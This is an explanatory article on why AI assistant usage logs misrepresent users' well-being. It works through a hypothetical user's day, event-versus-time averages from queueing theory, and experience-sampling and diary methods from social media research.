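# What AI usage logs miss about effects on users

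## What a usage log records and what it leaves out

A usage log is a computer service's record of what people do in it. When someone sends a message to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the service stores the text, the time and the account that sent it. This is also called event-based telemetry, because the service adds an entry only when an event happens in the system, such as a message, a click or a rating.

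Companies that run AI assistants rely mainly on usage logs to find out whether their products harm people. Logs work well for this when the harm is in the text, such as when an assistant gives dangerous instructions. They work less well when the harm or benefit is an outcome for the person, such as a change in mood, sleep, friendships, skill or health. An outcome can take weeks to appear, and it often appears when the person isn't using the assistant. How much a log can reveal about it depends on what each entry records and how much of the person's life goes unrecorded.

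### From one message to a percentage

Companies publish summaries of their usage logs but not the individual entries. A public collection called WildChat shows roughly what an entry contains. Its makers offered free access to ChatGPT's models to people who agreed to share their chats. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) lists what is recorded for each conversation: the full text of both sides, the model that answered, a timestamp, the number of turns, the detected language, the results of automatic moderation, the country and state, and a hashed IP address (a scrambled form of the user's network address). A company's own log also records the account and sometimes a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nothing in the entry describes how the user is doing unless the user writes about it. OpenAI does not collect users' gender either, and estimates it from first names,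 according to its *Download data and methodology*.

People cannot read billions of entries, so analysts use classifiers. A classifier here is a language model, like the one behind the assistant, with written instructions for sorting text into categories. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes an instruction to check whether the assistant's message contains a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie" and to answer yes, no or unsure. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications of this sort on more than 3 million conversations. Anthropic's system for the same purpose, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), finds common patterns across millions of Claude conversations without human reviewers reading them.

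*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors, reports the largest published finding of this kind. The study sampled 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of it. OpenAI continues the work in a data series called Signals. According to the Signals methodology page, software strips personal details from a message and detaches it from the account. A model then picks a label from a fixed list, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and analysts count the labels. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the counts to September 2026.

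In the 2025 study, nearly 80% of conversations were for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. The trade site PPC Land contrasted that figure with the industry's talk of AI as mainly an emotional support tool.

That 1.9% is a share of messages, not of people. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 messages each, so 1.9% is an average of about half a message per user per week. That average could mean that half of all users write one such message every week, or that one user in fifty writes about nothing else. Surveys, which count people, give much larger numbers. Gizmodo cited two alongside the study. In one, about half of adult users had turned to a chatbot for "psychological support" within a year, and in the other, about one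 in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships. OpenAI's sample excluded anyone with a declared age under 18.

Logs are still the best instrument for some purposes. Even at 1.9%, a sample of this size holds more than 20,000 messages about relationships and personal reflection, which is plenty to study. Logs also don't depend on users' memory. For another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used data donation, in which users export their own logs and give them to researchers. Their 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan provided 202,590 conversations from more than three years, which no donor could have listed from memory. Finally, logs can capture rare behavior. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, and a survey of ordinary size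 could easily miss those users.

### One day, three sessions

A hypothetical user, Marta, wakes at 7:00 and falls asleep at 23:00. At 8:10 she spends 10 minutes having the assistant tidy up a letter to her landlord. At 13:30 she spends 15 minutes asking whether a new tablet could explain her headaches. At 22:15 she spends another 15 minutes describing a quarrel with her sister and getting help drafting an apology.

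Each of these is a session, one continuous stretch of use from opening the assistant to leaving it. A session need not match a "conversation" in the log, since a user can return to the same conversation for weeks. The three sessions total 40 of Marta's 960 waking minutes, so the system records about 4% of her waking time. The other 920 minutes are unlogged intervals, when the system records nothing about her. The longest lasts eight and a half hours, from her question about the tablet to her message about the quarrel.

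Four kinds of information are missing from the record of that day, and they are missing for different reasons.

The most obvious thing the log leaves out is the user's state between sessions. She writes at 22:15 that she is upset, but the log doesn't show whether she had been upset all afternoon, became upset while typing, or lay awake afterwards. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a related point about long chat histories in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. A history records part of what happened, but what comes next also depends on the user's own interpretation, advice from other people and events outside the system. They consider a longer history better evidence, but not a substitute for studying the user.

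A log also leaves out what happens after a session. Marta may send the apology, rewrite it or delete it. She may stop taking the tablet. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that they "observe behavior but not outcomes" in their data. They can see that people ask health questions, but not whether the answers were accurate or helped. Anthropic (2025) built a tool that interviews people partly because its log analysis covered only what happened within conversations with Claude. Of the professionals it interviewed, 65% described AI's main role as working alongside them and 35% as doing the task for them, but in logged Claude use the split was 47% to 49%. One possible explanation Anthropic offers is that people rework the output after the chat ends, so a task that looks fully delegated in the log was actually a joint effort. It also lists other explanations, including a different sample of people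 and people describing their own use too favorably. The logs alone can't settle which is right, because any reworking happened outside the chat.

Some people are missing from the log altogether, or from the part that analysts see. If Marta gives up the assistant, the log shows only that her messages stop, as they would if she went on holiday or moved to a competitor. It can be just as hard to tell when someone started. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot assistant, had no marker for a user's first conversation and had to treat anyone absent for the first three months of the data as new.

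Many people use AI assistants from more than one company, so each company's log records only part of their use. Of the 36 people interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), 35 used language models: 33 used ChatGPT, 10 Gemini, 6 Claude and 15 something else. Those counts add up to 64, so many of the 35 used more than one assistant.

Deletion removes messages that were already logged. OpenAI's Signals sample excludes deleted conversations, users who opted out of having their messages used for training, and users who closed their accounts or had them closed by the company. These privacy rules are sensible, but they don't remove people at random. Someone who closes an account because their use had become unhealthy drops out of the sample, along with the months of messages that led up to that decision.

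Finally, the log leaves out the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the AI. Without an assistant at 22:15, Marta might have phoned a friend, or brooded, or written a worse apology that her sister liked better. If the chat replaced the phone call, that is displacement, and what she lost depends on what the call would have done for her. More generally, Li and colleagues note that when a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Even a complete film of all 960 minutes would show only the day that happened, so researchers need a comparison with people or periods without the AI.

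The same gaps hide benefits. Suppose the answer about the tablet sends Marta to a pharmacist, who spots a bad combination of medicines. The log would show a health question and no further messages, just as it would if she had ignored the answer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point to uses whose value doesn't appear in any employer's accounts, such as private help with coursework, making sense of symptoms before deciding whether to see a doctor, and Urdu–English translation, the largest single topic among their donors in Pakistan. The same person can also gain and lose at once. Anthropic invited its users to be interviewed, and 80,508 took part. One of them, a lawyer in Israel, saves time by having AI review contracts but asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" A log of that lawyer's work would show only the contracts and the AI's reviews of them.

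### Errors that the log itself can correct

Two other problems resemble these gaps, and the remedy for both is different, because the information is already in the log.

The labels given to logged conversations can be wrong. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a classifier to sort conversations into asking for information, asking for a task, and expressing feelings or reflections, then checked it against a human reader. The reader agreed with only 35% of the classifier's "expressing" labels. Most conversations with that label mixed a personal disclosure with a practical request, and the classifier gave too much weight to the disclosure. Human readers also disagree with each other. Researchers measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post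 by Thoughtful Technologist, cites a check of the labels in OpenAI's 2025 study in which kappa between human annotators on 149 conversations was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. Hicke and Tomlinson got 0.25 when two people judged whether a chat had completed the user's task.

Figures like 1.9% therefore have an error of unknown size, separate from whatever the log leaves out. Researchers can reclassify the logged text with a better classifier or a clearer definition, but they can't recover what Marta did at three in the afternoon, because it isn't in the log.

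The other problem is that analysts may have all of a person's sessions but never link them. In the Bing Copilot data, the share of chats devoted to more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% over six months of 2024, while simple look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 individual users through their successive conversations and found that they had hardly changed. The totals moved because new users with different habits had joined, but without linked sessions, it would have been natural to conclude that people were learning to use the tool for harder things. Linking can also show change within individuals. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared each donor's first three active months with the last three, the share of expressive conversations had risen by 13.7 percentage points, though that figure rests on the shaky label just described.

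Researchers can choose whether to link a user's conversations in a log, and privacy is a reason not to. OpenAI (2026) says the goal of Signals is "not to track individual usage", so it detaches messages from accounts. Phang and colleagues wanted to follow people over time, so they kept conversations tied to internal user identifiers but stored only the labels.

### Three ways to time a measurement

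Psychologists who study daily life have terms for different ways of timing a reading, and these terms fit usage logs well. *Using Experience Sampling to link Software Repositories with Emotions and Work Well-Being* (2018) gives the three standard types. Event-contingent sampling takes a reading when something specific happens, for instance after every meeting. Signal-contingent sampling takes one at each randomly timed prompt. Interval-contingent sampling takes one on a fixed schedule, such as every hour or every evening.

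Each method would record different parts of Marta's day. If her phone prompted her at six random moments a day, each prompt would have about a 4% chance of landing in a session, so on average one prompt every four days would find her using the assistant. The rest would cover the hours that the log leaves blank. *Mobile-Based Experience Sampling for Behaviour Research* (2015) describes the same difficulty in catching infrequent situations when sampling places, because people spend most of their time at home and at work, and random prompts seldom reach them anywhere else. An evening diary would give one reading every day, influenced by what she remembered and by the quarrel. Event-contingent sampling would record all three sessions but nothing outside them.

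A usage log is event-contingent, but its designers decide in advance what counts as an event, and they can choose only from what their software can detect. In a psychologist's study, participants usually report the events themselves. In a study of drinking, for example, they know when they have had a drink. Designers of a log can widen the range of events a little. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) had eight people spend two weeks with a browser extension that treated a later email on a related subject as an event and then asked a follow-up question about the earlier chat. This method would detect Marta's letter to the landlord if she sent it from Gmail, but it would miss the apology if she made it by phone.

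Researchers who use event-contingent designs know that some events go unrecorded, and *Analyzing Ecological Momentary Assessment Data with State-Space Models* (2023) suggests adding scheduled readings to pick them up. People open an AI assistant when something prompts them to, and how they feel then may be a poor guide to how they feel during the rest of the day, which is another reason to add scheduled readings.

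## A worked example: why moments of use misrepresent the rest of the day

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose Marta is in a low mood for a share *p* of her waking time. On average, she opens the assistant *a* times an hour while low and *b* times an hour the rest of the time. Suppose too that a classifier can tell, without error, whether she was low when she opened it. No real classifier is that good, so the model overstates how accurate the log would be.

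Marta is awake for 16 hours, so she spends 16*p* hours low and starts 16*pa* sessions in that time. In the other 16(1 − *p*) hours she starts 16(1 − *p*)*b* sessions. Dividing the low-mood sessions by the total gives:

share of sessions in low mood = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

This share is an event average, the average of some state over the moments when the person uses the system. The quantity *p* is a time average, the average of the same state over all waking time. Le Boudec (2019), in *Palm Calculus Part 1 The Importance of the Viewpoint*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the difference with an imaginary railway. The operator tracks its trains and finds that 5% are late, but in a survey of passengers, the chance of being late is 30%. Both figures can be right if a late train carries about eight times as many passengers as a punctual one.

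### Three versions of Marta

The table gives three sets of habits over a 16-hour day.

| Marta's habits | Hours low per day | *a* | *b* | Low-mood sessions per day | Other sessions per day | Share of sessions in low mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns to the assistant when low | 1.6 (10%) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.44 | 53% |
| Withdraws when low | 1.6 (10%) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.44 | 2% |
| Is low for twice as long, but turns to the assistant half as often | 3.2 (20%) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 56% |

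In the first row, more than half of Marta's sessions begin in a low mood, although she is low for only a tenth of the day. An analyst who took the log as a fair sample of her day would think she was low more than five times as much as she is.

Some evidence suggests that people use assistants this way. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, many people described turning to conversational AI when they were lonely or sad, often because their existing support felt insufficient. But people who talk less when they feel low have little reason to join such a discussion, and a link between mood and a habit can look weaker when measured in the moment. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt Researchers Conclude Mood Does Not Usually Influence Smoking Habits* (2002) describes a study in which 304 heavy smokers kept real-time electronic diaries. Their smoking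 seemed less directly related to their mood than researchers had thought.

In the second row, Marta is low for just as long, but she rarely uses the assistant at those times. The log now shows about one low-mood session a month, which makes her look content.

The third row is the most worrying for a company that watches for harm. Marta's time in a low mood has doubled to 3.2 hours a day. She also opens the assistant half as often when low, perhaps because she is too tired to type or has found that it doesn't help. The two changes cancel out, so the log still shows 1.6 low-mood sessions a day. Her other sessions fall by about one a week, and even that drop would disappear if *b* rose from 0.1 to 0.1125.

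So we can calculate the product *pa* from the count of low-mood sessions, but not *p* alone. Adding the count of other sessions doesn't help, because that count depends on another unknown, *b*. The log in the first row would look the same if Marta were low for half the day, opening the assistant 0.2 times an hour when low and 0.18 times an hour otherwise.

The same ambiguity can hide a benefit. If low-mood sessions fall from 1.6 to 0.8 a day, the assistant may have helped Marta halve the time she spends in a low mood, or she may feel low as much as before but use the assistant half as often when she does.

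### When moments of use are a fair sample

If *a* equals *b*, the formula reduces to *p*, and the sessions are a fair sample of Marta's day. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a well-known result of this kind called "Poisson arrivals see time averages", or PASTA. It applies to arrivals that follow a Poisson process, which means they occur at random at a steady average rate, regardless of when the last one occurred. Wolff (1982) proved that the share of these arrivals that find a system in some state equals the share of time the system spends in that state. The main condition is that future arrivals must not depend on what the system has done so far.

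While proving that result, Wolff showed that the expected number of arrivals who find the system in a given state is the arrival rate times the expected time spent in that state. This is the product *pa* again. *Performance Model for Similarity Caching* (2023), a paper on computer storage, generalizes PASTA to arrivals whose rate changes with the state, as Marta's does. In both proofs, arrivals can change the system, so the formula still holds if a session improves or worsens Marta's mood, provided that *p* includes those effects and each label describes her mood when she opened the assistant.

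The two averages can agree even when arrivals aren't Poisson. *On Arrivals That See Time Averages* shows that, in a system whose overall behavior is steady, the averages match if and only if an arrival is equally likely whatever state the system is in at that moment.

When queues violate this condition, arriving customers can find the system either busier or emptier than it is on average. *How nearly do arriving customers see time-average behavior* gives the example of customers who come in rare, heavy bursts. Most of them find a long queue, although the system is usually empty. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) describes the opposite case, in which each customer's service ends before the next customer arrives. Every customer then arrives to an empty queue, but someone who checked at a random time might find a customer being served.

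Marta's sessions can be a biased sample even if her mood never prompts her to open the assistant. If she uses it mostly in the evening because she is free then, and evenings are also her worst hours, the log will overstate how much of the day she feels low. Wolff also covers this case, in which the arrival rate varies over time and an average taken over arrivals gives more weight to busy periods.

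Lathia, Rachuri and colleagues (2013), in *Contextual Dissonance*, compared an average over moments of phone use with an average over the whole day for the same people. They collected sensor data from 22 people's phones for up to a month and divided the hours from 8:00 to 22:00 into 15-minute periods. The phones recorded movement in 10.6% of all periods, but in 29.7% of the periods when people were using them. A researcher with data only from moments of use would have concluded that these people moved nearly three times as often as they did.

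The same study asked people about their mood, and the answers depended on what triggered the question. Negative feeling averaged 2.05 on the study's scale just after a call or text message, and 1.39 after the screen had been on for a short while. These figures are weaker evidence than the movement data because neither trigger was a plain random prompt, so there is no time average to compare them with. The statistical test also treated repeated answers from fewer than 20 people per trigger as independent.

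### Sicker patients have fuller records

Hospital records have the same problem, because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. Medical researchers call this informed presence. As Vader, Shu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Informed presence in electronic health record data*, patients generally contribute more data when they are sick than when they are healthy.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) measured the size of the effect in 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. The researchers chose these patients because an anesthesiologist had rated their health, partly by direct assessment, so the ratings didn't depend only on how full the records were. They counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had laboratory results. Patients with a disease that constantly threatened their lives had 5.05 times as many such days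 as healthy patients, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis and other factors. For medication orders, the ratio was 6.85. A quarter of the patients had no laboratory results, so a study that requires them will tend to leave out healthy people.

Vader and colleagues illustrate a remedy called inverse intensity weighting, which gives less weight to observations made when observations are frequent. Applying it to the first row of the table means dividing Marta's 1.6 low-mood sessions by *a*, which is 1, and her 1.44 other sessions by *b*, which is 0.1. The results are 1.6 and 14.4, so low-mood sessions make up 10% of the weighted total.

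They tried the method on records of 271 children who had received organ transplants, to see whether steroids were associated with cytomegalovirus in the blood. Without weighting, the rate of infection was 1.83 times as high with steroids (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 3.28). With weighting, the ratio fell to 1.37 (0.73 to 2.57), so the data were now consistent with no association.

A company could correct Marta's log in the same way if it knew *a* and *b*. But calculating *a* requires dividing her low-mood sessions by the number of hours she spent in a low mood, which is the number the company is trying to find.

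### What random prompts add

Random prompts, a method also called experience sampling, avoid this circularity because their timing doesn't depend on the user's mood. *The Role of PASTA* (2006) states the underlying principle that the average of observations made at Poisson times converges on what an ideal observer would find by watching continuously.

Actual schedules are usually more regular than a Poisson process. In *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, participants received eight prompts a day, at random times within 105-minute blocks between 8:00 and 22:00. The general condition allows such schedules as long as they cover the day evenly and don't depend on how people feel.

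Suppose Marta's phone asks about her mood five times a day for two weeks. Suppose also that she answers all 70 prompts and that being asked doesn't change how she feels. If she is low 10% of the time, about seven of her answers will show it. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.1 × 0.9/70) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points. An estimate of 10% would then have a rough 95% range of 3% to 17%, which easily rules out the 53% that the log suggests. It isn't precise enough to track one person closely. If Marta's low time doubled to 20% and she did another two weeks of prompts, the expected difference of 10 points would be only about 1.7 times its own standard error. For an average over 100 people like her, the error would be a tenth as large.

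In practice, answers are not independent, because moods last. *Daily emotional inertia and long-term subjective well-being among people living with HIV* reports a carryover from one day to the next of 0.45 for negative emotions and 0.38 for positive ones, where 0 means none. If answers to successive prompts were correlated at 0.45, which is only a guess for prompts a few hours apart, Marta's 70 answers would hold about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 3.6 to about 5.8 points. In *Early warning signals in psychopathology*, moods carried over more strongly in people with more severe symptoms. All else being equal, the estimates would be least precise for the people a company has most reason to worry about.

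### Whether a model could infer the missing hours

A company can partly infer Marta's mood between sessions from the gaps, the time of day and the text of her messages in its logs. In the first row of the table, she opens the assistant about once an hour during a low spell and about once every ten waking hours otherwise, so three sessions in one afternoon would suggest a low spell. She might also write that she has been miserable since Tuesday, which would give the company some evidence about hours it didn't record.

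Hospital records show how informative timing can be. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They predicted whether patients would survive three years, using either the results of a laboratory test or only the timing of doctors' orders for it (time of day, day of the week and frequency). Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of 174 tests.

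But Agniel and colleagues knew which patients had survived, so they could learn how each pattern of orders related to survival. A company with only a log doesn't know how its users fared. It can see that Marta opened the assistant three times in an afternoon, but not whether she was feeling low or had a deadline.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Suppose Marta withdraws when low, as in the second row, and sends nothing for 1.6 hours. The chance of such a silence is about 97% if she was low throughout and about 85% if she wasn't low at all. Even an analyst who knew all her rates would raise the probability that she was low from 10% to only about 11%.

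To interpret these patterns, a company has to calibrate its model on people for whom it has both the log and a separate measure of mood. The loneliness study collected this kind of data. Participants answered an app's prompts for a week while the app recorded their calls, text messages and time in communication apps. A company could use such data to estimate *a*/*b*, which is how many times more often people open the assistant when they are low than when they are not. Dividing the odds that a user is low during a session by this ratio gives the odds that they are low at any given waking moment. With a ratio of 10, this turns the 53% in the first row into the correct 10%.

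The correction works only while the ratio stays the same. In the third row Marta's ratio has fallen to 5, but a company that still used 10 would convert her 56% into 11%, when the true figure is 20%. It would see almost no change even though her low time had doubled. A new version of the assistant could shift the ratio for many users at once, so a company relying on the correction would have to keep sending random prompts to some of them.

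## Phones, games and social media: adding prompts and diaries to logs

Researchers who study social media and video games encountered the limits of usage logs before ChatGPT existed. They have sent prompts to teenagers' phones at random times, collected evening diaries for months and, in a few cases, persuaded games companies to share the play records of people who also answered surveys. Their results show how well these methods work and where they fail.

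### Three ways to ask about a day

Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable*, describe a typical experience sampling study of Dutch teenagers. Each teenager received six short surveys a day by phone for three weeks, 126 in all. The surveys arrived at random moments within fixed blocks of time, which made them hard to plan around. In each one, the teenagers reported how many minutes they had spent on Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp in the past hour. They then answered questions about the present moment, such as "How happy do you feel right now?", on a scale from 0 to 6. Other questions covered self-esteem and closeness to friends. Participants earned €0.30 for each survey they completed.

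Researchers usually set up such a study in software. With *momenTUM* (2026), an open-source platform, a single file holds the questions, the schedule, the random time windows and the rules for when a prompt expires, so another team can run the same study.

*Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study in which 479 Dutch teenagers aged 14 to 18 filled in a diary every evening for 100 days. They received 34 to 38 questions at 20:30 and could start answering until midnight, with reminders at 21:15 and 22:00 for anyone who hadn't finished. They answered "How happy did you feel today?" on a scale from 0 to 100, along with similar questions about self-esteem and friends. They also reported how long they had spent on each of their three favorite platforms, and the researchers told them to look this up in their phone's screen-time record. A daily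 diary interrupts people less often than random prompts do, so it can run for longer, but the answers depend more on memory.

The day reconstruction method covers a whole day in one sitting. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast, the trip to work or an argument, and note when each began and ended. For each episode, they then record what they were doing, who was with them and how they felt. Researchers can weight each rating by the length of the episode to estimate the average over time. If Marta rates 14 hours of her day at 4 and 2 hours at 1, the estimate is (14 × 4 + 2 × 1)/16, or about 3.6.

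This method needs no prompts during the day, but it relies entirely on memory. A ten-minute chat with an assistant could easily go unmentioned in an episode called "morning at home". To help with this, Marta could first check a usage log to see when she used the assistant, then fill in the rest from memory.

### Comparing people with themselves

Prompts and diaries produce many answers from each person, so researchers can compare each person with themselves. The usual first step is person-mean centering, which subtracts a person's average from each of their answers.

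Suppose Marta spends 20 minutes of a typical hour on her phone and rates her happiness at 4 on average, while her sister spends 5 minutes and averages 5. Comparing the sisters suggests that more phone use goes with less happiness. But suppose Marta rates her happiness at 4.5 after hours with 30 minutes of phone use, and at 3.5 after hours with 10. Once we subtract her averages, 10 extra minutes of phone use go with an extra half point of happiness, which is the opposite of the pattern between the sisters.

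Centering removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same during the study, such as upbringing or income, but not the effect of things that change. For example, a failed exam could make Marta unhappy and lead her to scroll more. Pouwels and colleagues reduced this problem by asking about use in the past hour and current mood, so that the use came before the mood. Their statistical model also accounted for mood at the previous survey.

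In an evening diary, both answers describe the same day, so it is harder to tell which came first. A teenager may have watched more YouTube because the day was already going badly. Experiments in which people give up a product for a while are a better test of whether using it makes their days worse.

### Faked answers, missed prompts and reactivity

Diary researchers long relied on paper and had to trust the times participants wrote down. *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) describes a test of whether those times could be trusted. Patients with chronic pain had to record their pain at three set times a day for 21 days. Some used a paper diary in a binder that secretly recorded when they opened it. Others used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry and had features to keep them on schedule.

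Patients with the paper diary handed in cards reporting entries within 15 minutes of 90% of the assigned times. The binders showed that they had made only 11% of the entries on time. On 32% of days they never opened the binder, yet they claimed to have made more than 90% of their entries on those days. They must have written many of the cards from memory or in advance. With the electronic diary, actual compliance was 94%, though the extra features may partly explain this.

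The experiment matters for any study that compares logs with self-reports, because a completed form is weak evidence that someone answered at the time. Phone apps solve most of this problem by recording when people answer and closing the survey after a while. In the 100-day diary, teenagers who missed an evening could add a day at the end of the study instead of filling in the missed one from memory. A time stamp doesn't show who wrote an entry, though, and a participant can now have an AI assistant write it.

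An honest study still has missing answers, and they do the most damage when people are more likely to miss a prompt in certain moods. Suppose Marta answers 80% of prompts when she feels fine but only 40% when she is low. The formula for her sessions applies here too, with *a* and *b* now standing for her chances of answering. If she is low 10% of the time, the share of her answers that show it is

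(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.04/0.76 ≈ 5%

Her overall compliance would be 76%, which looks respectable, but the study would find only half of her low time.

Researchers do at least know how many prompts Marta missed. In this example, she reported a low mood at 4% of all the prompts sent and missed 24%. Sampling error aside, the true share of low moods is therefore between 4%, if she felt fine at every missed prompt, and 28%, if she felt low at all of them. Researchers can't set such limits from a usage log, because it doesn't list the moments when Marta could have opened the assistant but didn't.

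Compliance in the Dutch studies was mostly around this level. Teenagers completed 82.8% of the evening diaries over the 100 days. They earned €1 for each one, plus bonuses and raffles, and the researchers contacted anyone who missed three in a row. Pouwels and colleagues ran their three-week study twice with the same group of teenagers, six months apart. Of the 387 in the first round, 312 took part in the second, and completion fell from 77% to 58%. Fatigue is one likely reason, but a COVID-19 lockdown had also ended just before the second round. With 58% completion, the upper and lower limits in a calculation like Marta's would be at least 42 percentage points apart.

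Ahmadi, Shi and Banad (2026) write in *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* that reviews pooling many such studies report high average compliance but large differences in design, samples and payment. They add that these reviews don't show that shorter surveys always get more answers. Average compliance also doesn't show whether people skip prompts when they feel bad, which matters more to anyone looking for harm.

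Answering questions can also change the behavior or feeling a study measures, an effect called reactivity. A teenager who rates closeness to friends six times a day may start to worry about it or decide to message someone. Someone who looks up their screen time every evening could end up reducing it.

The 100-day diary provides a partial check on whether answering the questions changed how teenagers felt. A gradual change would have made their answers drift over the study, but the day of the study explained only 0.3% of the variation in each teenager's happiness, 0.2% in self-esteem and 0.0% in closeness to friends. This check would miss a change that set in during the first few days and then lasted. To find one, researchers would have to assign some participants at random to answer fewer surveys.

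### Prompts that adapt to the person

Studies can reduce the burden on participants by asking only the questions worth asking at that moment. Ahmadi and colleagues built a system that uses a person's recent answers to choose which six of 18 questions to ask next and whether to wait 30 minutes or 1, 3, 4 or 12 hours before asking them. A statistical model proposes the questions and the delay, then a small language model makes the final choice and explains it.

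The researchers tested the system on 4,372 survey records collected from 79 students at Leiden University in March 2020. Because the data already included the students' next answers, the researchers could score each choice against a selection made with knowledge of those answers. Adding the language model did not improve the choices. On a scale where 1 matches that selection, the questions scored 0.832 with the language model and 0.852 with the statistical model alone, and timing scored 0.818 in both cases. The language model may have made the choices easier to follow, since one expert, who was involved in the project, preferred the complete system's response in 15 of the 20 comparisons where the expert had a preference.

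No participant has yet received prompts from this system. The test also included only cases in which the student answered the next survey, so it can't show whether adaptive prompts would lead people to miss fewer surveys. Choube, Le and colleagues (2025) are at a similarly early stage with *GLOSS*, a system that uses language models to interpret data from phone and watch sensors. They propose using it for personalized prompts, among other uses, but leave a detailed evaluation of that use for later.

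Adapting prompt times to mood would also bring back the bias of event averages. Suppose the system prompts Marta every 30 minutes when she is low and every four hours when she isn't. If she is low 10% of the time and answers every prompt, 47% of her answers will come from low moments. Researchers could correct this with inverse intensity weighting, though, because they chose the two rates.

### How well people know their own screen time

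Usage logs are much better than memory for measuring how much people use something. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that logged people's media use, mostly on phones, and also asked them to report it. Across 66 comparisons from 44 studies, the correlation between logged and self-reported use was 0.38, which means the self-reports account for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

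The averages were wrong as well. Only three of 49 comparisons had an average self-report within 5% of the logged average. The other 46 were split evenly between overestimates and underestimates, so researchers can't fix the problem by subtracting a standard amount. In the most extreme case, people reported an average of 73 minutes, while the logged average was 4 minutes.

Parry and colleagues point to evidence that people's errors in estimating their own use are systematic. Several studies found that accuracy depends on how much a person uses the medium, and one found that it is related to the person's well-being. Random errors would mostly make real links between use and well-being look weaker, but errors related to well-being can make a link appear where none exists. If unhappy people overestimate their screen time, a survey will show heavier use among them even when the logs show no difference.

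Parry and colleagues also looked at questionnaires about problematic use, which cover such things as feeling unable to stop. Across 40 comparisons, the correlation between questionnaire scores and logged use was only 0.25. Poor measurement may partly explain the weak correlation, but the questionnaires probably also measure something different from time. People differ in how much phone use they find distressing, so a company that looked only for its heaviest users would miss many of the people who say their use is a problem.

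Logs of screen time have errors of their own. Some count an app running in the background as active use, and some devices don't allow tracking at all. People who know that software is tracking them may also change what they do. In the 100-day diary study, the researchers couldn't install tracking software on iPhones, which most of the teenagers had, so they asked participants to copy the times from the phone's own record.

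### Different effects on different teenagers

Even perfect measurements of time spent would not show how that time affects people, and the effects may differ from person to person. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) sent six surveys a day for a week to 63 teenagers aged 14 and 15. On average, the teenagers felt neither better nor worse when they had used social media in the past hour.

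The researchers then estimated the link separately for each teenager. After passive use, such as looking at other people's posts, 46% felt better, 44% felt little or no change and 10% felt worse. An average close to zero can therefore hide both people who do badly and people who benefit.

These percentages are uncertain. The 10% is about six teenagers. Each participant gave about 34 answers on average, and a correlation based on 34 answers has a standard error of about 0.17. The cutoff for counting as better or worse was a correlation of 0.10, so chance alone could put some teenagers in the wrong group. The statistical model pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group average, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. The differences also depended on what the researchers measured. For social media as a whole, Beyens and colleagues found clear differences between teenagers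 in the link between mood and whether they had used it passively, but none for active use, such as posting and messaging, or for the number of minutes. For Instagram alone, teenagers differed in the link between mood and minutes of passive use, but not in the link between mood and whether they had used it.

Pouwels and colleagues repeated their study to examine whether teenagers who react badly to social media still do so six months later. In both rounds, they estimated how social media use was linked to happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends for each of 297 teenagers. The teenagers' average happiness was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the rounds, but the correlation for the effect of social media on happiness was only 0.11. The correlation was 0.25 for the effect on self-esteem and 0.05 for the effect on closeness to friends. Between the rounds, 51% of the teenagers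 moved between the groups with a positive, negative or negligible effect on happiness, and only 3% were in the negative group both times.

The effects may change as friendships and circumstances change, and a lockdown between the two rounds could have changed them more than usual. Or the individual estimates may be too noisy to repeat. The teenagers also reported their use in eight separate items in the first round but as a single total in the second. Either way, three weeks of data are a poor basis for labeling a teenager as vulnerable and acting on the label half a year later.

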